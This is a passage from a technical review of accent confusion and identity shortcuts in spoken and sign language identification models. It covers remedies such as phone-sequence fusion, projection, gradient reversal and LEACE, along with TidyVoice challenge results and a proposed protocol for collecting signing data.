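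GEO depended far more on order and was the most accurate of the three on accented speech. On American English, reversing quarter-second chunks lowered its accuracy by only 6.7%. Short patterns seem to have been enough when the accent was familiar, while longer sequences mattered when the sounds resembled those of another language. But GEO's training differs from that of the other two models, and three models are too few to establish that sensitivity to order protects against errors caused by accent.

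A second experiment complicates the explanation that longer sequences protect a model against accents. Bafna and Wiesner cut clips into windows, had the model label each window separately, and took a majority vote. In one collection, everyone reads the same English passage, so differences in wording cannot affect the result. On accents other than American, GEO did better with shorter windows. It was right 97.2% of the time with one-second windows and 88.5% with eight-second windows. Bafna and Wiesner suggest that it had overfitted to long sequences spoken in common accents.

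ECAPA-TDNN showed the opposite pattern, improving from 49.0% with one-second windows to 72.1% with eight-second ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model does capture some long-range information. The improvement could also come from having more sounds to average in a longer window before the model predicts a language. Voting over short windows is therefore a simple fix for some models but harms others.

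### Adding a sequence of speech sounds

Their main remedy adds a phonetic recogniser, which transcribes the clip as a sequence of phones, or individual speech sounds, without assuming a particular language. A small transformer processes this sequence. The system joins the transformer's output to ECAPA-TDNN's embedding, and a new final layer chooses the language. Bafna and Wiesner trained the added parts on VoxLingua107 and left ECAPA-TDNN unchanged, so the system received no extra accented speech.

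The table shows accuracy averaged over speakers. FLEURS contains read speech in 102 languages, mostly by native speakers, and EdAcc contains English conversations.

| Model | FLEURS | Accented English, Common Voice | Accented English, EdAcc | Accented German and French |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 89.3% | 34.5% | 47.9% | 63.8% |
| Phone sequence only | 52.9% | 47.3% | 37.3% | 48.4% |
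| Average of both models' outputs | 89.5% | 46.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| Combined model | 86.6% | 68.9% | 57.4% | 73.0% |

On Common Voice, the combined model doubled ECAPA-TDNN's accuracy on accented English. The test set is only 3.9 hours long, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap: 24% to 48% for ECAPA-TDNN and 61% to 76% for the combined model. Averaging accuracy over accents instead of speakers gives a smaller improvement, from 57.0% to 81.6%. On FLEURS, the combined model had 2.7 percentage points lower accuracy, or about a quarter more errors. Averaging the two models' outputs avoided that drop but lost most of the improvement on Common Voice.

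Using only the phone sequence made accent-related confusions much less common, and errors on English were similar across accents. But this approach identified languages poorly overall, getting barely half of the FLEURS clips right. The acoustic information that leads to accent confusions also helps identify the language of ordinary speech.

Bafna and Wiesner attribute the improvement to information about sequence, but their comparisons suggest that the phones themselves also mattered. When they replaced the phones with sound categories found by a clustering program, the combined model still received a sequence, but its accuracy on accented English in Common Voice was only 48% to 52%. Training the combined model on the same phones in scrambled order would show how much their order contributes.

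Transcripts from ordinary speech recognisers can help in a similar way. Kukk and Alumäe ran every clip, whatever its language, through an English and an Estonian recogniser, and trained a text classifier on the frequencies of four-letter sequences in the output. Adding this classifier to their acoustic model raised accuracy on non-native Estonian from 51.8% to 69.5% and left accuracy on native Estonian almost unchanged at 99.5%.

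### Removing an accent direction

Another approach changes only the embedding. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, released in October 2026, applies it to five MMS models that cover from 256 to 4,017 languages. The largest model labelled only 14% of clips as English in Svarah, a collection of Indian-accented English, compared with 57% in L2-ARCTIC and 93% in ALLSSTAR, two other collections of non-native English. Most of the misclassified clips were labelled as the speaker's first language, or as a language related to it or in contact with it.

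To find the accent direction, the researchers train a linear classifier to separate embeddings of native English speech from embeddings of native speech in the first languages of the people in the test collections. The classifier has one weight for each number in the embedding, and these weights, scaled to length 1, form the direction. The researchers then remove this direction from each embedding, using the same formula that Liu and colleagues used for speakers, and pass the result to the original final layer. Neither step requires recordings of accented speech or retraining the language identifier.

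The correction raised the share of clips that the models labelled as English by 51 to 71 percentage points on Svarah and 17 to 24 points on L2-ARCTIC. It had little effect on ALLSSTAR, where few clips needed correcting. Removing random directions instead did not help. The correction made a "negligible" difference to how often the models identified native English and native speech in the other languages. If it had pushed everything towards English, the models would have started to label native Hindi as English too.

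The direction is less specific to accent than the term suggests, because the classifier separates English from other languages and nobody in the data used to find the direction speaks with a foreign accent. The direction therefore includes any difference between the English recordings and the others, which could be in vocabulary, pronunciation or the speakers themselves. Non-native English lies between the two groups along this direction, which fits the idea that it shares sounds with both. Native speech can still be identified after the direction is removed, which suggests that the embeddings contain enough other information to identify it.

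The native speech used to find the direction and to measure the drop in performance all came from FLEURS, though from different parts of it, so the drop could be larger on other kinds of recording. English was the target language in every test, so the results do not show whether the same method would help a model identify Hindi spoken with an English accent.

### Shortcut or evidence

*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion* holds that a language identifier should recognise the language a person is speaking, whatever their accent. On this view, a model that labels Pieter's English as Dutch has used a shortcut. The shortcut works on ordinary benchmarks, where most people speak their first language, but it fails elsewhere, mainly for migrants and speakers of regional varieties. Kukk and Alumäe point out that language identification is often the first step in services these people depend on.

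The opposing view is that accent is useful evidence of language. A Dutch accent in English consists of Dutch sounds and sound sequences, the kind of cue that the TidyLang organisers want systems to use. Bafna and Wiesner accept that accent and language usually go together, and that short sound patterns are very useful when they do. A system that ignored these patterns would lose much of its evidence, especially on clips with only a word or two.

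The two views can be reconciled, because the weight the accent should have depends on how often speakers with that accent use each language. Suppose 95% of the Dutch-accented clips in the training data are in Dutch and 5% are in English. The accent then favours Dutch by 19 to 1. If the words in one of Pieter's clips favour English by 10 to 1, and the two cues are independent, the model should still answer "Dutch". Weighting the accent this way would produce the fewest errors in an archive with the same mixture of clips. On a help line where half of the Dutch-accented callers speak English, the accent favours neither language, and the same weighting would send many callers to the wrong place.

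Accent is evidence mainly of which languages a person knows. How well it predicts the language of a clip depends on who is speaking and in what setting. If every Dutch-accented clip in the training data were in Dutch, nothing in that data would train the model to rely on the words when they conflict with the accent.

Kukk and Alumäe combined their acoustic model with transcripts and gave the two equal weights. If they chose the weights by testing on native speech, the transcripts received almost no weight, because the acoustic model was far more accurate there.

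Training on accented speech can correct the weight a model gives to accent, because it separates accent from language, just as training on bilingual speakers separates person from language. Patra, Sah and Jyothi (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Speech*, studied clips in which people switch between English and another language. MMS ranked Hindi and English as its top two languages for 509 of 3,136 Hindi–English clips. After further training on 80 clips of Hindi-accented English, it did so for 915. Training on 80 clips of mixed speech instead made it more likely to detect English in clips that were entirely Hindi. The benefit did not carry over to other accents, so each accent would need its own examples.

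A model can also use the accent without confusing it with the language. Titus and colleagues' early dictation system recognised Indian English only 38% of the time when the alternative was Hindi. They then made Indian English a separate class during training and counted an answer in that class as English. This raised accuracy on Indian English to 66% with almost no effect on the average across users. By contrast, in *Geolocation-Aware Robust Spoken Language Identification*, Wang, Shim and colleagues (2025) encouraged their model to treat all accents of a language alike. They trained it to predict a single location on the globe for each language, wherever the speaker was from. Their best version raised accuracy on a test set of dialects and accents by 7.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 73.4%.

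### Accents in signing

Signers have accents too. *Visual foreign accent in an emerging sign language* (Sandler, Belsitzman and Meir, 2020) studies deaf people from Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin village in the Negev desert with its own sign language. Younger villagers also use signs from Israeli Sign Language (ISL), and other ISL users notice at once that the villagers' signing looks different.

The researchers compared the vocabulary of 14 village signers with that of seven users of Israeli Sign Language. The villagers held their hands more loosely and simplified movements. For "flower", Israeli signers raise the hand while opening the fingers, but the villagers only opened the fingers. About 10% of the villagers' signs had no movement, which never happened in the other group. Signs without movement also occur in the village language, so this looks like the influence of a first language on a second.

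The researchers also compared stories by two village women with versions of the same stories by one native user of Israeli Sign Language.

| Feature | Village signers | Israeli signer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Back of the hand faces the viewer | 68% of frames | 38% of frames |
| Idle hand keeps its shape before or after a two-handed sign (one story) | 22 of 40 signs | 7 of 35 signs |
| Hand stops short of touching the body (same story) | 9 of 37 signs | 1 of 29 signs |

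Some of these differences could be personal habits, since there were so few storytellers. But users of Israeli Sign Language commonly have the impression that the villagers sign differently, and the vocabulary study also suggests that they do.

Other pairs of sign languages show similar effects. Sandler and colleagues mention a handshape that American signers form by touching the tips of the thumb and index finger, while Mexican signers touch the thumb to the first knuckle. Quinto-Pozos (2008), in *Sign language contact and interference*, found that along the border between the two countries, a signer's background sometimes predicts whether they carry such features into their second language. But some signers adopted the small differences of their second language and showed no interference.

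Not every unusual feature comes from the first language. Chen Pichler, Koulidobrova and Palmer (2019), in *Modality-(in)dependent Second Language Learning*, review experiments in which deaf people copied signs from an unfamiliar sign language. Deaf signers from Beijing held the still parts of American signs for 0.11 seconds on average, compared with 0.033 seconds for an American signer. Deaf Germans sometimes moved the arm from a joint too close to the body, an error that hearing beginners also make. The reviewers cannot tell whether such errors come from the learners' first sign languages or affect all learners, because they lack detailed descriptions of movement in those languages.

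The two kinds of accent would cause different mistakes in language identification. Carry-over from Greek Sign Language might lead a model to label British signing as Greek, whereas a learner's hesitation need not favour any particular language. Machines can detect at least the difference in fluency. In *American Sign Language Recognition Using RF Sensing* (2020), a classifier used radar recordings to distinguish native signers from people imitating signs. None of the sign language identification studies described so far reports results for people using a second sign language.

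Regional and social styles could have a similar effect. *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (2024) notes that American Sign Language has regional vocabulary and social varieties such as Black ASL. Fewer than 6% of deaf children in the United States encounter a sign language in early childhood, so proficiency also varies among deaf adults. A dataset may capture little of this variety. The *BBC-Oxford British Sign Language Dataset* (2021) is large but has only 39 signers, all working in broadcast television, and it contains few of British Sign Language's regional signs. The staff of one university centre filmed all the Austrian signs in Spreadthesign, so a model could learn that group's local style as if it were the whole language.

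Accent also complicates the proposed test of SignCLIP on bilingual signers. If the model labelled a Greek team member's British Sign Language as Greek Sign Language, it might have recognised the signer or detected a Greek accent. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by also testing Greek signers who are absent from the training data and as fluent in British Sign Language as the team member. If the model made the same mistake about as often with them, recognising individuals could not be the main cause.

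## Reducing the model's reliance on identity

If a model labels Eleni's British Sign Language as Greek Sign Language, a researcher can change the training clips, the loss or the finished embeddings. The change must weaken the link between Eleni and Greek Sign Language while preserving what distinguishes the two languages. This is hardest with nested data, in which Eleni never uses British Sign Language.

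### Changing who is in the training data

The simplest remedy is to record more people. In Chaibub Neto and colleagues' voice data, classifiers tended to score lower on shuffled labels when there were more people to memorise. But sign language datasets have few signers. *A Signer-Invariant Conformer and Multi-Scale Fusion Transformer for Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (Haque, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes four widely used ones, with 9, 18, 25 and 50 signers.

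Pooling such collections could also let a model identify the language from the type of video, because the Saudi clips come from smartphones and one set of German clips comes from television weather forecasts. If none of the Greek signers uses another sign language, recognising any one of them still reveals the language, however many there are.

Multilingual people weaken the link between identity and language, but the shortcut remains useful in random batches. As calculated earlier, memorising which two of 41 languages each signer uses would still lower the loss by 3.02 of the 3.71 nats available. A researcher can remove this advantage by filling a batch of 448 only with clips of people who use both Greek Sign Language and British Sign Language, with half the clips in each language. Recognising Eleni then excludes none of the texts and doesn't lower the loss, while identifying the language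 from her signing excludes half of them and lowers it by 0.69 nats. Training would have to rotate through different pairs of languages, and each pair would need enough bilingual signers.

Speech generators are a cheaper source of crossed data. In *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried this for the reverse problem of recognising a speaker in any language. They took 3,495 recordings from the training speakers and used the voice-cloning program Qwen3-TTS to imitate each voice in ten languages, producing 349,500 artificial clips.

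The cloned voices were good enough to train on but did not improve on real recordings. The EER was 0.950% with real speech, 1.022% with cloned speech and 0.999% with both. Li and colleagues suggest that differences between real and synthetic speech may have offset the benefit of more languages.

If Eleni's Greek clips are real and her English clips are cloned, a language identification model can also learn to label anything that sounds synthetic as English. To prevent this, the researcher would have to clone her voice in Greek too and use the same proportion of cloned speech in every language.

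### Altering the clips

Researchers can also remove some identifying information from a clip before the model processes it. Haque and colleagues express 86 body, hand and face points relative to a box around the signer's torso, which adjusts for distance from the camera. Their system had a word error rate of 13.07% on new signers, but that figure is for the whole system and does not show how much the adjustment contributed. The adjustment also keeps differences in body proportions, such as forearm length. SignCLIP's anonymised poses remove more identifying information, but Moryossef and colleagues could still identify many signers from poses anonymised in the same way.

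Randomising the body may work better than standardising it. A researcher could rebuild each training pose with arm lengths drawn at random from the same range for every language. Arm length would then provide no information about the language, although the signer's rhythm still could.

The equivalent for speech is to shift the pitch and timbre of each clip randomly, or to convert the clip to a voice drawn from one pool shared by all languages. If Greek clips received only Greek voices, the converted voice would still reveal the language. Strong conversion can distort pronunciation, and changing the pitch can disturb the tones that distinguish words in some languages.

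Another option is to train the model to give a clip and its altered copy similar embeddings. *Removing Speaker Information from Speech Representation using Variable-Length Soft Pooling* (2024) does this with a contrastive loss. It also trains the model to predict later parts of the recording, because the contrastive loss can erase linguistic information along with the voice. The transcripts that Olev and Alumäe compared remove the most speaker information, since they omit most of the voice.

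All these methods depend on a judgement about which features are not linguistic. Someone who randomises arm length, for example, assumes that it does not distinguish languages. This assumption is safe, but it comes from knowledge of signing and not from the training labels.

### Adversarial training with gradient reversal

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that learns to identify the signer or speaker from the embedding. The encoder, which produces the embedding, learns to make this harder while still supporting language identification.

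*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) implements this with a gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the second classifier. The layer leaves the embedding *z* unchanged on the way forward. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient, which indicates how each weight should change, by −*λ*:

*R*(*z*) = *z*, d*R*/d*z* = −*λI*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The person classifier still learns to recognise people, but an encoder weight *w* changes according to

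*w* ← *w* − *η* (∂*L*_language/∂*w* − *λ* ∂*L*_person/∂*w*),

where *η* is the learning rate and the two *L* terms are the classifiers' losses.

Suppose raising a weight increases the language loss at a rate of 0.3 and the person loss at a rate of 0.5. With *λ* = 0.2, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training still lowers the weight, but more slowly. With *λ* = 1, it is −0.2, so training raises the weight, which makes the person harder to identify but also makes language identification worse.

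This training can be unstable. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) warns that a single unusual clip can produce a very large gradient, and mentions capping the gradient's size as a remedy. *Disentangled representation learning for multilingual speaker recognition* (2022) removes language information rather than speaker information. On each batch, it first trains the language classifier to recognise the language, then trains the embedding to make that classifier fail.

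Adversarial training can also appear to remove identity when it has not. The classifier used in training may no longer be able to recognize the signer or speaker, while a different classifier still can. Researchers therefore need to train a new probe on the finished embeddings.

### Comparing clips of the same person

A conditional contrastive loss draws every wrong candidate from the same person as the correct one, so recognising the person no longer helps the model. The loss is InfoNCE with the sum restricted to that person's clips or texts. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) explains that a property shared by all the candidates cannot help to pick out the right one.

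Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, using the same task and recordings of 251 English speakers as van den Oord and colleagues. Each update used recordings of only one speaker, and the speaker changed between updates. Linear classifiers trained on the embeddings then identified speech sounds and speakers.

| Training loss | Speech sounds identified | Speakers identified |
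|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary InfoNCE | 63.6% | 93.4% |
| Conditional, speaker also given to the scoring function | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Conditional, speaker not given | 63.8% | 72.0% |

The conditional loss hid some of the speaker's identity without harming the recognition of speech sounds. But speakers could still be identified with 71% accuracy, far above the 0.4% expected from guessing among 251 people. The loss removes one reason for the model to encode the voice but does not penalise it for doing so.

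van den Oord and colleagues found a similarly small gain on speech sounds when they allowed wrong candidates from the current recording. Accuracy was 64.6% with candidates from a mixture of speakers and 65.5% with candidates from the same speaker. The much larger gain described earlier occurred when they excluded the current recording, which otherwise already supplies candidates in the same voice.

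With nested data, this remedy also removes the incentive to identify the language. If all the candidates for a clip of Eleni come from her own clips, every text has the Greek tag, so identifying the language does not help the model find the right one. With crossed data, some candidates come from her British clips and have a different tag, so the model has to use her signing to choose between the languages.

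### Projecting identity out of finished embeddings

Nuisance attribute projection deletes directions from finished embeddings, as Liu and colleagues did with speaker directions. To remove identity, a researcher would use the directions that best separate the average embeddings of people who use the same language. If the columns of a matrix *V* are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new embedding is

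*z*′ = (*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*z*.

The number of directions is a compromise. Removing too few leaves identity behind, and removing too many may damage information about the language.

*LEACE* (2023) makes the target exact. It proves that a linear classifier can predict a label no better than a constant answer if and only if the embeddings for every label have the same average. The method equalises those averages while changing the embeddings as little as possible, as measured by the mean squared distance. Its formula is

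*r*(*z*) = *z* − *W*⁺*PW*(*z* − *μ*).

*μ* is the average of the embeddings, and the matrix *W* rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* selects the directions correlated with the label, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation with the label.

In one test, LEACE removed gender from embeddings of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of how differently it treated men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised that measure to 0.158, so the retrained classifier still treated men and women differently.

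The guarantee is also limited to linear classifiers and to the data used to calculate the averages. A nonlinear classifier could still tell apart two signers with the same average embedding if one signer's clips vary more than the other's.

Nested data cause a more serious problem. For the four invented signers from earlier, LEACE moves every average embedding to (0, 0), so a linear classifier can no longer identify the language. Equalising the signers' average embeddings only within each language preserves the language distinction, including any part the model learned by recognising the signers.

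### The limit on nested data

The same problem affects every identity penalty, linear or not. Let *Z* be the embedding, *S* the person and *L* the language. The mutual information *I*(*Z*;*S*) measures how much the embedding reveals about the person, and *I*(*Z*;*S* | *L*) measures how much it reveals about the person once the language is known. Neither can be negative.

The information that an embedding provides about the person and the language together can be added up in either order:

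*I*(*Z*;*S*) + *I*(*Z*;*L* | *S*) = *I*(*Z*;*L*) + *I*(*Z*;*S* | *L*).

In nested data, the person determines the language, *L* = *g*(*S*), so *I*(*Z*;*L* | *S*) = 0. This leaves

*I*(*Z*;*S*) = *I*(*Z*;*L*) + *I*(*Z*;*S* | *L*).

It follows that *I*(*Z*;*L*) ≤ *I*(*Z*;*S*), so an embedding that contains no information about the person contains none about the language either. For example, suppose 41 equally common languages have eight signers each. Identifying one of the 328 people takes 8.4 bits. Of these, 5.4 identify the language and the other three distinguish the eight people who use it. A model that identifies the language perfectly has to keep the 5.4 bits, however it obtained them.

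A weaker requirement is to remove only the other three bits, so that *I*(*Z*;*S* | *L*) = 0. This allows perfect language identification, but it also allows the shortcut. If a model recognises Eleni in an early layer and passes on only "Greek", its embedding is *Z* = *g*(*S*). This meets the requirement because, once the language is known, the embedding contains no further information about the person. A model that identifies the language perfectly from the signing itself produces the same embedding, so no penalty calculated from *Z*, *S* and *L* can distinguish the two.

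Such a penalty may still help in practice by making a network less likely to overfit to individual signers, and applying it to early layers might leave too little computation for a lookup. *LEACE* describes a way to erase a property from every layer in turn, fitting each correction after the previous one has taken effect. But the proof applies to any layer's output, so success would depend on how the network learns. To guarantee that the model uses the signing, the researcher needs either crossed data or outside knowledge about which features are linguistic.

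Partly crossed data reduce the conflict between penalizing all identity information and identifying the language, but do not remove it. If each person uses two of 41 languages equally, an embedding that contains only the language provides 4.4 bits of information about the person, because it excludes everyone who does not use that language. The conflict disappears in batches of people who all use the same two languages equally, because the person and the language are then independent.

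He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a related result for a yes-or-no task and a yes-or-no attribute that are imperfectly associated. If the embeddings keep any linear information about the task, a linear method cannot hide the attribute both in the whole population and among people with the same task label. In their chest X-ray example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute is a chest tube. The lung was collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

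After LEACE removed information about the tube from the embeddings, the tube appeared well hidden in an ordinary test, where a classifier detected it less accurately than would be possible from the diagnosis alone. Yet it was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In response, He and colleagues removed only the differences within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE. That may be the right aim for a medical privacy problem, but in nested data, where each signer or speaker uses only one language, the model can still use identity to infer the language.

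### Evidence from the TidyVoice Challenge

The 2026 TidyVoice Challenge tested the reverse problem, in which systems had to decide whether two recordings were of the same person, whatever languages they were in. Language is the misleading cue in this task, and because the training speakers are multilingual, researchers can measure what happens when they remove it. Farhadipour and colleagues report that the baseline's equal error rate was 3.07% on the 808 development speakers, 9.06% on an evaluation list that included new languages, and 11.59% on a list with only new languages.

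*Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) compared projection with adversarial training. For the projection, Hosseini-Kivanani averaged each development speaker's embeddings in each language and subtracted one language's average from another's. Because both averages come from the same speaker, the difference mainly reflects the change of language. She then removed the 30 strongest directions among these differences from the 256-dimensional embeddings. For the adversarial version, she trained the baseline for ten more epochs with a gradient reversal layer and a language classifier.

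Li and colleagues also used gradient reversal, but with a larger pretrained model, w2v-BERT 2.0. They trained the language classifier by itself until it stopped improving, then began training the speaker embedding against it.

In *Dual-LoRA*, Shangguan, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison. They froze a pretrained network and trained small additional matrices, with and without an adversary. They also tried an "anchored" adversary, which shares its classifier with a separate branch of the network that learns to identify languages. They wanted the adversary to penalize real language cues rather than speaker traits that merely accompany a language.

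The table shows EERs on the development speakers. Hosseini-Kivanani's projection results include score normalisation, which adjusts each score by comparing the recordings with those of other speakers.

| Team and model | Remedy | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hosseini-Kivanani, ResNet34 | Projection | 2.70% | 2.18% |
| Hosseini-Kivanani, ResNet34 | Adversary | no matched result | 4.39% |
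| Li and colleagues, w2v-BERT 2.0 | Adversary | 0.950% | 0.937% |
| Shangguan and colleagues, ResNet293 | Adversary | 1.63% | 1.53% |
| Shangguan and colleagues, SamResNet100 | Adversary | 1.25% | 1.07% |
| Shangguan and colleagues, w2v-BERT 2.0 | Adversary | 1.25% | 0.96% |

Hosseini-Kivanani favours projection, but her adversarial result has no proper control. The baseline had an EER of 2.97% without score normalisation, which rose to 4.39% after ten more epochs of training with the adversary. The adversary, the extra epochs, or both could have caused the rise. A fair comparison would require training the baseline for ten more epochs without the adversary.

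The strength of the penalty may also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues multiplied the reversed gradient by 0.1 twice, so only a hundredth of it reached the encoder. Hosseini-Kivanani used a weight of 0.5 and a reversal factor that rose quickly towards 1, so her penalty was roughly 50 times as strong as theirs for most of the training. She interprets her result as a trade-off between hiding the language and recognising the speaker. But strength cannot explain all of the difference, because Shangguan and colleagues also raised their adversarial weight to 0.5 and their results still improved.

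Freezing the pretrained network may have protected their system. In a separate comparison without an adversary, they found an EER of 2.05% after retraining a whole network and 1.66% after training only the additional matrices. Further training can therefore hurt performance even without an adversary, so the missing control matters more.

A weakness of the projection result is that Hosseini-Kivanani calculated the directions from the development speakers and chose how many to use based on the score for those same speakers. On the evaluation list that included new languages, projection lowered the error from 8.92% to 8.40%. This reduction of 0.52 percentage points matched the one on the development set, but it was only 6% of the original error, compared with 19% there.

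Her paper describes this system as top of the leaderboard, but an entry with identical scores ranked 28th of 42 in the TidyVoice Challenge's official results. On the list with only new languages, that entry's error was 12.15%, slightly worse than the baseline's 11.60%. Language directions calculated from 40 languages may not describe 38 others well.

Li and colleagues do not report a comparison on the evaluation lists in which only the adversary differs either. Their adversarial system had errors of 2.96% on one list and 5.02% on new languages, compared with 3.06% and 4.34% for a version without the adversary. The version without the adversary also trained on more data, so the adversary may not have caused the worse result on new languages.

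The controlled comparisons suggest that adversarial training helps modestly. They do not show that projection is better, and no team reports both remedies on the same model with matched training. The anchored adversary lowered the EERs of Shangguan and colleagues' three models slightly further, to 1.52%, 0.98% and 0.91%.

Even their best system kept much of the language information it was meant to remove. A new probe identified the language from that system's speaker embeddings 49.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% with the ordinary adversary and 72.7% with no adversary. Always answering "English" would have been correct only about 23% of the time, since that was English's share of the development recordings.

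### Subtracting one score from another

Farhadipour's dual-path system has one branch trained to recognise speakers and another trained to identify languages. A subtractive path removes language information from the speaker embedding, and an additive path is meant to recover useful information lost in the removal. The system also subtracts the score for matching languages from the score for matching speakers.

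Farhadipour (2026), in *TidyVoice WPT + Dual-Path Fusion (Odyssey 2026)*, reports what each part contributes to speaker recognition:

| Version | Development EER | EER, list including new languages | EER, new languages only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speaker branch only | 3.01% | 8.27% | 9.54% |
| Subtract the language score | 2.20% | 6.07% | 7.48% |
| Subtractive path | 2.21% | 7.15% | 8.91% |
| Additive path | 2.25% | 7.14% | 9.82% |
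| All parts combined | 1.88% | 5.61% | 7.22% |

Subtracting the score did better than either path alone on both evaluation lists, and the combination added little more. A further speaker branch, score normalisation and calibration lowered the last two errors to 3.16% and 4.35%.

For language verification, Farhadipour reverses the subtraction. In the invented system described earlier, a matching language added 0.4 to the score and a matching voice added 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 whenever the voices match leaves 0.4 for every pair in the same language and zero for every other pair, which separates the two groups perfectly.

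A researcher could not have found the right amount, 0.6, from nested data, which contain no pairs of one person in two languages. Any deduction from zero to just under 1 separates the remaining pairs perfectly, so a researcher could choose zero, see a perfect score and leave the shortcut in place.

A system can also keep the misleading information and adjust for it. *AMECxSV* combines the speaker score with facts about the trial, such as whether the languages match and how long the recordings are. On new speakers from the development data, this lowered the official system's EER from 3.15% to 2.42%. Penagarikano and colleagues applied the same idea to language verification by scoring same-speaker and different-speaker pairs separately.

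These results show that removing or adjusting for a misleading cue can help when the training data are crossed. They transfer only partly to sign language identification. A TidyVoice adversary distinguishes about 40 languages, each with many recordings, whereas an adversary for language identification may have to distinguish thousands of people from a few clips each. Most signing data are also nested, so the adversary would penalise information about the language along with information about the person.

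### A protocol for a new sign model

A group building a model to identify Greek, British, German and French Sign Language could recruit 30 people for each language who sign only that one, and 16 bilingual signers for each of four pairs: Greek–British, British–German, German–French and French–Greek. That makes 184 people, 62 of whom sign any given language.

Each person records 40 ten-second clips per language over two days, for a total of about 28 hours across all participants. They describe pictures so that written prompts do not influence the signing. Every studio records at least two languages with the same cameras and background. Bilingual signers record both languages on each day and alternate which comes first. For each pair of languages, half of the bilingual signers should have learned one language first and half the other, because otherwise a foreign accent could reveal the language.

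The group records each signer's pseudonym, studio, session, age, handedness, first sign language and fluency. It then divides the data by person:

| Signers | People | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| One language | 80 | All clips | – | – |
| One language | 20 | – | All clips | – |
| One language | 20 | – | – | All clips |
| Two languages, both in training | 16 | Both languages | – | – |
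| Two languages, one hidden | 16 | First day of one language | – | Second day of that language, and all of the other |
| Two languages, development | 16 | – | Both languages | – |
| Two languages, new | 16 | – | – | Both languages |

The signers with one language hidden during training provide the most direct test, as in the matched comparison proposed for speech. Their second-day clips in the language used for training show whether the model still works on new recordings of them. The new bilingual signers are a control for accent and fluency. The test and training sets should use different pictures so that the model can't use the subject of a clip to identify its language.

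The group should first train a model without any remedies, then add one remedy at a time. A sensible order is to randomise body proportions, then build batches from bilingual signers of one language pair, and finally add an adversary that predicts the signer's identity within those batches. The group should train each version at least three times, from the same pretrained weights and for the same number of steps. It should choose the adversary's strength on a development set that includes bilingual signers. If the set had only monolingual signers, the group might select the model that uses the shortcut most effectively.

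The report on the model should give macro accuracy separately for new monolingual signers, new bilingual signers and hidden languages. It should state how many errors on hidden languages are predictions of the language the signer used in training. Confidence intervals should come from resampling signers, because 1,280 clips of 16 signers are not 1,280 independent observations. A probe for signer identity within one language, compared against an untrained network, would show how much identity information remains in the embeddings.

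Suppose the results are as follows:

| Test clips | Plain model | Model with remedies |
|---|---:|---:|
| New monolingual signers | 93% | 91% |
| New bilingual signers | 86% | 88% |
| Known signers, language seen in training | 97% | 92% |
| Known signers, hidden language | 62% | 84% |

The plain model is 24 points worse on signers it saw in training, when they use a language withheld from training, than on new bilingual signers. If the model is recognising the person, most of those errors should match the language that person used in training. The remedies reduce the gap to four points, although they appear to do slight harm on the usual test with new monolingual signers. If the group cannot find bilingual signers, it can still randomise the poses, share studios between languages and test on new people, but it should report the model's reliance on identity as unknown.
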